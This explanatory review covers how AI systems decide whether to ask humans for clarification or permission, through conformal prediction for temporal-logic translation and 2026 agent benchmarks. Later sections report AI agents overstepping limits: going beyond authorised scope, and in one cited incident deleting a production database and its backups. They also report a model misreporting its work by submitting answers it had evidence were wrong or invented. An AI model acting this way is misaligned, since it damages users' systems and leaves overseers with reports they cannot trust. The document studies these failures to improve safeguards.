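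People don't need to know logic to label runs, but labelling isn't easy. *Learning Formal Specifications from Membership and Preference Queries* (Shah, Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier studies in which people were relatively poor at giving yes-or-no verdicts and more accurate at saying which of two examples they preferred. Its method therefore mixes the two kinds of question. It assumes that nobody prefers an unacceptable run to an acceptable one.

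Suppose the laboratory supervisor would rather see the robot enter carrying a washed chemical than enter empty-handed and unwashed. This preference rules out H3, which forbids the first and permits the second. H1 remains in the set because it forbids both. The robot still doesn't have permission to do either. A comparison can give it permission for a new run only if the supervisor considers that run at least as good as one they have already accepted.

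Comparisons usually provide less information than labels. In simulations with automata, each time the penalty for requesting a label doubled, the program replaced labels with comparisons, using about two comparisons per label. A simulated teacher answered both kinds of question, so the experiment does not show whether people would make fewer errors overall. The method can detect some errors, such as when someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. It can then ask the person to correct those answers or leave them out.

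The length of the run also matters, because a supervisor judging an eight-hour log may overlook the one wash that decides the verdict. Roy and Huang's program avoids this by checking short runs first, so the teacher usually sees one of the shortest runs on which two candidates differ. For H1, H2 and H3, the four events "pick up, put down, wash, enter" are enough. But a run this short can omit something the supervisor needs to know. For example, washing may make the robot safe after it handles some chemicals but not others. If the question doesn't name the chemical, the supervisor may answer correctly for one while the robot is handling another.

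## How current AI systems decide to ask

The laboratory supervisor could also write the rule down as "Don't bring chemicals into the kitchen." Language models can translate this sentence into a temporal-logic formula, but it leaves much the same doubt as the labels did. It could mean H3, which concerns only what the robot is carrying, or H2, which also covers residue on the gripper. Some recent translation systems estimate when they are unsure and ask for help. In other systems, a language model acts on the instruction directly, without a formula, and decides whether to check with anyone first.

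### Conformal prediction

A language model can assign a confidence to each possible translation, but it often assigns high confidence to wrong ones. *Conformal prediction* uses these confidences to build a set of translations that contains the correct one at a chosen rate. It needs a calibration set, a collection of earlier instructions whose correct translations are known.

Suppose there are 19 such instructions and the designer accepts a 10% error rate:

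1. For each instruction, the program calculates a score, which is 1 minus the confidence that the model gave to the correct translation. A high score means that the model did badly.
2. It sorts the scores and takes the 18th smallest as its threshold. In general, for *D* instructions and an error rate α, it takes the score at position (*D* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
3. For a new instruction, it keeps every translation for which 1 minus the confidence is at or below the threshold.

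If the new instruction comes from the same source as the other 19, the score of its correct translation is equally likely to be in any of the 20 places in the sorted order. With probability 18/20 it is among the 18 lowest, and then the set contains the correct translation. This holds even if the confidences are inaccurate, because inaccurate confidences only make the sets larger.

The robot acts if the set has one member and asks otherwise. Suppose the model gives H3 a confidence of 60%, H2 30% and H1 10%. With a threshold of 0.75, the set includes every translation with a confidence of at least 25%. These are H2 and H3, so the robot asks. With a threshold of 0.5, the cutoff rises to 50%, so the set includes only H3 and the robot acts. Unlike computing a posterior, this method needs no prior and no model of the supervisor. But the 90% rate is an average over instructions, and it can be much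 lower for an unusual kind of instruction.

### Building a formula one symbol at a time

*ConformalNL2LTL* (Sundarsingh, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to LTL. The program builds a formula one symbol at a time by prompting a language model with the instruction, the robot's skills and the formula so far. It repeats each prompt ten times, and its confidence in a symbol is the share of valid replies that give that symbol.

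One example uses five replies instead of ten. The instruction is "Pick up the red box and place it in storage", and the formula so far is "F(". Two replies name the red box, one names a red package, one names a green bottle, and one is malformed. The program discards the malformed reply and treats the package as another name for the box, so the box gets 75% of the remaining replies and the bottle gets 25%.

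Each question depends on the earlier answers, so the program cannot calibrate the questions separately. Instead, it gives each calibration formula one score, based on the lowest confidence that either of two language models gave to the correct symbol at any step. A threshold based on the worst step covers all the steps together. The program then chooses each new symbol as follows:

- If the first model's set contains one symbol, the program adds it to the formula.
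- If the set contains several, the second model produces its own set, and the program keeps only the symbols in both. If one remains, the program adds it.
- If several remain, the user chooses.
- If none remains, or the user sees that the correct symbol is missing, the translation stops and counts as a failure.

Sundarsingh and colleagues prove that the finished formula is correct with probability at least 1 − α, as long as the user always picks the correct symbol when the program offers it. They tested the method on delivery and transport instructions, with GPT-4o as the first model and DeepSeek v3 as the second. They ran ten repetitions, each with 200 instructions for calibration and 20 for testing.

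| Target | Correct formulas | Formulas needing the user's help | The same, without the second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 94.4% | 0% | 30% |
| 97% | 96.8% | 2.5% | 36% |
| 99% | 99.2% | 4% | 36.5% |

The success rates are close to their targets, and the second model removes most of the questions. A version that always took the first model's most frequent reply got 87.4% of formulas right on a sample of 182 instructions.

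The assumption about the user is doubtful. Most of the models' mistakes were misplaced brackets. For "Go to monument 3, take a picture and stay there", the first model put "stay there" outside the "eventually", so the formula requires the robot to be at the monument from the start. A user could prevent such an error only by knowing where a bracket belongs in a half-finished formula. The participants in Siu and colleagues' study often misjudged even finished formulas.

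### Accepting one formula or none

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) object in *SCP-NL2TL* that a set of formulas is not useful to a planner, which executes only one. Their method takes a single formula from any translator and either accepts or withholds it.

The decision to ask depends on a score that averages two warning signs. For the first, one language model turns the formula back into English, and another rates how well the result matches the original instruction. The second is inconsistency across five runs of the translator, measured as the share of translations outside the largest group of equivalent formulas.

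Consistency alone is weak evidence that a translation is correct. When instructions were translated into signal temporal logic, translations that stayed the same across runs were still wrong 37.5% of the time. One instruction required a condition to hold from 3 to 12 time units after each occurrence of an event. The translation attached the interval to the whole rule, so the rule applied only between 3 and 12 time units after the start. The formula was valid and its English version read fluently, but comparing it with the instruction exposed the mismatch.

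The program sets the threshold using *n* translations already known to be right or wrong. It picks the most lenient threshold at which the number of wrong translations accepted, plus one, is at most α(*n* + 1). With 200 translations and α = 10%, it may accept up to 19 wrong ones. The probability that a new translation is both wrong and accepted is then at most α.

That probability counts every instruction, including those whose translations the program withholds, so the error rate among accepted formulas can be much higher. GPT-5.2 got almost half of the signal temporal logic translations wrong, and with α = 10% the program accepted 34.7% of all its translations. If accepted errors reached the 10% limit, about 29% (0.10/0.347) of the formulas sent to the robot would be wrong. A translator trained for SpaTiaL, a logic of spatial relations, made fewer mistakes. The program accepted 88.9% of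 its formulas, so at the same limit about 11% of those sent to the robot would be wrong. For LTL, errors were so common that no threshold met the limit when Wang and colleagues calibrated all difficulty levels together, and the program withheld every translation.

Across 18 combinations of difficulty and α in signal temporal logic, the average rate of accepted errors stayed below α or within sampling error of it. With a standard conformal threshold on the same scores, the rate exceeded α in 13 of the 18. Better scoring could raise the acceptance rate by only a limited amount, because 114 instructions in the benchmark appear with conflicting reference formulas, and no program could tell from the instruction alone which formula its writer meant.

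### What a robot can do with several formulas

The objection to sets holds for a planner that accepts only one formula as its goal, but it is much weaker for safety rules, because a conservative shield can enforce several candidates at once. If a set contains H2 and H3, and such sets include the intended rule 90% of the time, a shield that enforces both will enforce the intended rule at least that often without asking anyone. Some planners, such as PUnS, can also pursue several formulas together.

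ConformalNL2LTL could supply the set. Instead of asking the user to choose a symbol, as it does now, it could continue with each symbol and build a formula along every branch. With probability at least 1 − α, one branch would have the correct symbol at every step, so the set would contain the correct formula. This guarantee would not depend on the user's skill with logic.

Neither paper tests this idea, and it has drawbacks. The number of branches can grow quickly. The set can also become useless when the allowed error rate is low. With 200 calibration formulas and a 99% target, the threshold rises to 1 if a model never proposed some correct symbol for at least two of the formulas, and every possible formula then passes. The formulas may also conflict. If one allows delivery of a parcel only to the office and another only to the storeroom, a robot enforcing both cannot deliver it anywhere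 and has to ask.

### When the instructions change

Both guarantees assume that future instructions are *exchangeable* with the calibration examples, which means that shuffling them together would not change any probabilities. In practice, people must keep giving similar tasks in similar words and meaning the same things by them. The guarantees also cover only one instruction at a time. If each translation has an independent 5% chance of being wrong, a robot that receives 20 instructions has a 64% chance of getting at least one wrong rule.

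New kinds of instruction break the assumption. Sundarsingh and colleagues calibrated their program on deliveries and tested it on communication, conversation with people, and exploration. For targets of 95%, 97% and 99%, it got 79.5%, 80.5% and 84.5% of formulas right, respectively. Moving the robot to a laboratory with a sink and a shelf does not by itself break the assumption, because a translation counts as correct only if it is logically equivalent to the intended formula, whatever the building contains. This is true even though candidates that agreed in the old laboratory may disagree in the new one.

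At the 99% target, the program's share of failed translations rose from about 1% to 15.5%, but the share of formulas that needed the user's help rose only from 4% to 6%. Most errors occurred because the correct symbol was missing from one or both models' sets. A set with one member no longer meant that the member was probably right.

SCP-NL2TL screens for unfamiliar instructions before translating them. It represents each instruction as a list of numbers, measures the distance to the nearest known instructions, and defers if the distance is unusually large. The researchers set this filter to defer at most 5% of ordinary instructions. They calibrated the system on one difficulty level and tested it on another, with a 10% limit on accepted errors (α = 10%). Without the filter, accepted errors exceeded the limit in four of the six combinations. With it, they exceeded the limit in one, at 15.1%,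 where the new instructions were not unusually far from the known ones. Accepted errors also exceeded 10% in two of the three tests with no change of difficulty, so the change does not explain all of the excess.

A filter on wording cannot detect a change in meaning. If the old supervisor meant H3 by "Don't bring chemicals into the kitchen" and a new supervisor writes the same sentence but means H2, the wording is just as familiar as before.

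### Agents that lack information

Many agents have neither a formula nor a calibrated threshold for deciding when to ask. Three benchmarks from 2026 measure how such agents behave when their instructions leave something out. They test what language models do when they rely on their own judgement about whether to ask. They provide no evidence about how well the enforcement methods work, because none of them includes a shield, a learned automaton or a set of candidate rules.

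*HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark): Do Agents Know When to Ask for Help?* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 300 programming and database tasks, each with three to five essential facts removed or made unclear. One database question, for example, asks about "quick pit stops" without defining "quick". The agent cannot find or guess these facts, but it can ask a simulated human, who supplies a fact only if a question targets it and otherwise replies that the question is irrelevant.

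The agents' score for asking is the harmonic mean of *recall*, the share of missing facts they obtained, and *precision*, the share of their questions that were relevant. The score is low if either is low. An agent that obtains four of five missing facts by asking 50 questions, only four of them relevant, has 80% recall but 8% precision, and scores 14.5%.

Four leading models solved 86% to 91% of the database tasks within three attempts when they had all the facts, but only 5% to 39% when they had to ask for missing ones. On the programming tasks, their success rates fell from 67–85% to 1–9%. GPT-5.5, which the researchers tested later, did best on the programming tasks when it had to ask, solving 32%. The missing facts were hard to identify in advance. Claude Opus 4.6 obtained 61% of them in the database tasks when it could explore the database, and 11% when it had only the task description.

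Claude Opus 4.6 did not always ask for help when it noticed a problem. Trinh and colleagues identified 20 database runs in which it could ask for help but pursued the wrong objective or made something up. In 8 of them, it submitted its answer despite explicit evidence that the answer was wrong. An enforcer that compares candidate rules avoids this failure because it asks automatically when the rules disagree.

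The researchers trained Qwen3 32B, a smaller open model, with a reward of 0.3 for each relevant question, a penalty of 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one, and a final reward for the share of facts it obtained. After training on 120 tasks, its recall, precision and success rate improved on 30 new tasks of the same kind. A model trained only on databases also asked better questions about programming, and vice versa. But the reward requires a list of the missing facts, which the researchers had because they had removed those facts themselves.

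### Agents that lack permission

An agent may know every relevant fact and still need permission. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) contains 156 short scenarios with four possible responses: act, ask for permission, ask for a missing fact, or refuse. It includes 48 pairs of scenarios that are meant to differ in only one feature. In one pair, a user asks an agent to clean up generated files, and the agent proposes moving a file to the bin in one scenario and deleting it permanently in the other.

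Three computer-science students labelled the 156 scenarios and disagreed about the right response in 77 of them. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.543 for whether to act at all and 0.437 across all four responses. If a learner treated every such label as certain, conflicting labels could quickly eliminate all its candidates.

Ten models matched the students' majority label in 50.6% to 73.4% of cases. Matching the majority was a poor test of judgement. A simple keyword rule that Pochampally wrote after looking at the scenarios matched it 69.1% of the time, more often than eight of the models, yet the rule's decision changed in only 9 of the 48 pairs. Rewording the question without changing its meaning also changed how often a single model chose to act, by up to 52.5 percentage points.

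All ten models asked less often when they had to do the task themselves than when they judged a proposed action. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite chose to ask in 47.5% of cases when judging, but in only 4.2% when it had tools and had to act. The experiment does not isolate the cause, because the agents with tools also had to work out the action themselves and saw no mention of permission. But it suggests that a model's answers about when it would ask do not reliably predict when it will.

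The difficulty almost disappeared when the models had an explicit written policy. Three of the models then chose correctly between acting and asking at least 97% of the time. This fits the laboratory example, where any of the three rules is easy to apply but it is hard to find out which one the supervisor means.

### Agents with vague instructions

AI agents acting on vague instructions can do serious damage to live computer systems. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a reported incident in which an agent working on a test system deleted a company's production database and its backups. The researchers built 69 kinds of maintenance task from real incidents and documented software behaviour. Each has 32 versions, which differ in how clearly the instruction states the action, how clearly it identifies the target, and how much damage a mistake could do. Five combinations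 of model and agent software attempted all 2,208 versions in isolated containers, with routine confirmation prompts switched off. A program then checked what each agent had changed.

The agents changed the wrong thing or went beyond the authorised scope in 55.8% to 67.8% of the runs in which they acted, or 27.0% to 46.3% of all runs. How precisely the instruction identified the target mattered most. When an agent acted, it made the correct change and stayed within scope in 67.9% of runs if the instruction named the target exactly, but in 8.6% if the instruction used only a vague description such as "the old one".

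The agents acted almost as often when a mistake could spread or be irreversible (64.0% of runs) as when it would be contained (65.5%). Ji and colleagues compared only two levels of damage, so a larger difference might have had more effect. Still, an agent that weighed the burden of asking against the harm of a mistake should ask more often when a mistake could do more damage.

Agents asked in 1.7% to 44.5% of runs, depending heavily on the model and the software around it. Codex-5.1-mini asked in 31.8% of runs in OpenAI's own Codex software and in 10.5% in another program, OpenCode. Ji and colleagues suspect that Codex makes asking a more prominent option. They recommend training models to ask and making questions easy to send. They also recommend a safeguard outside the model. The operating system could intercept destructive commands and require confirmation regardless of what the model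 had decided.
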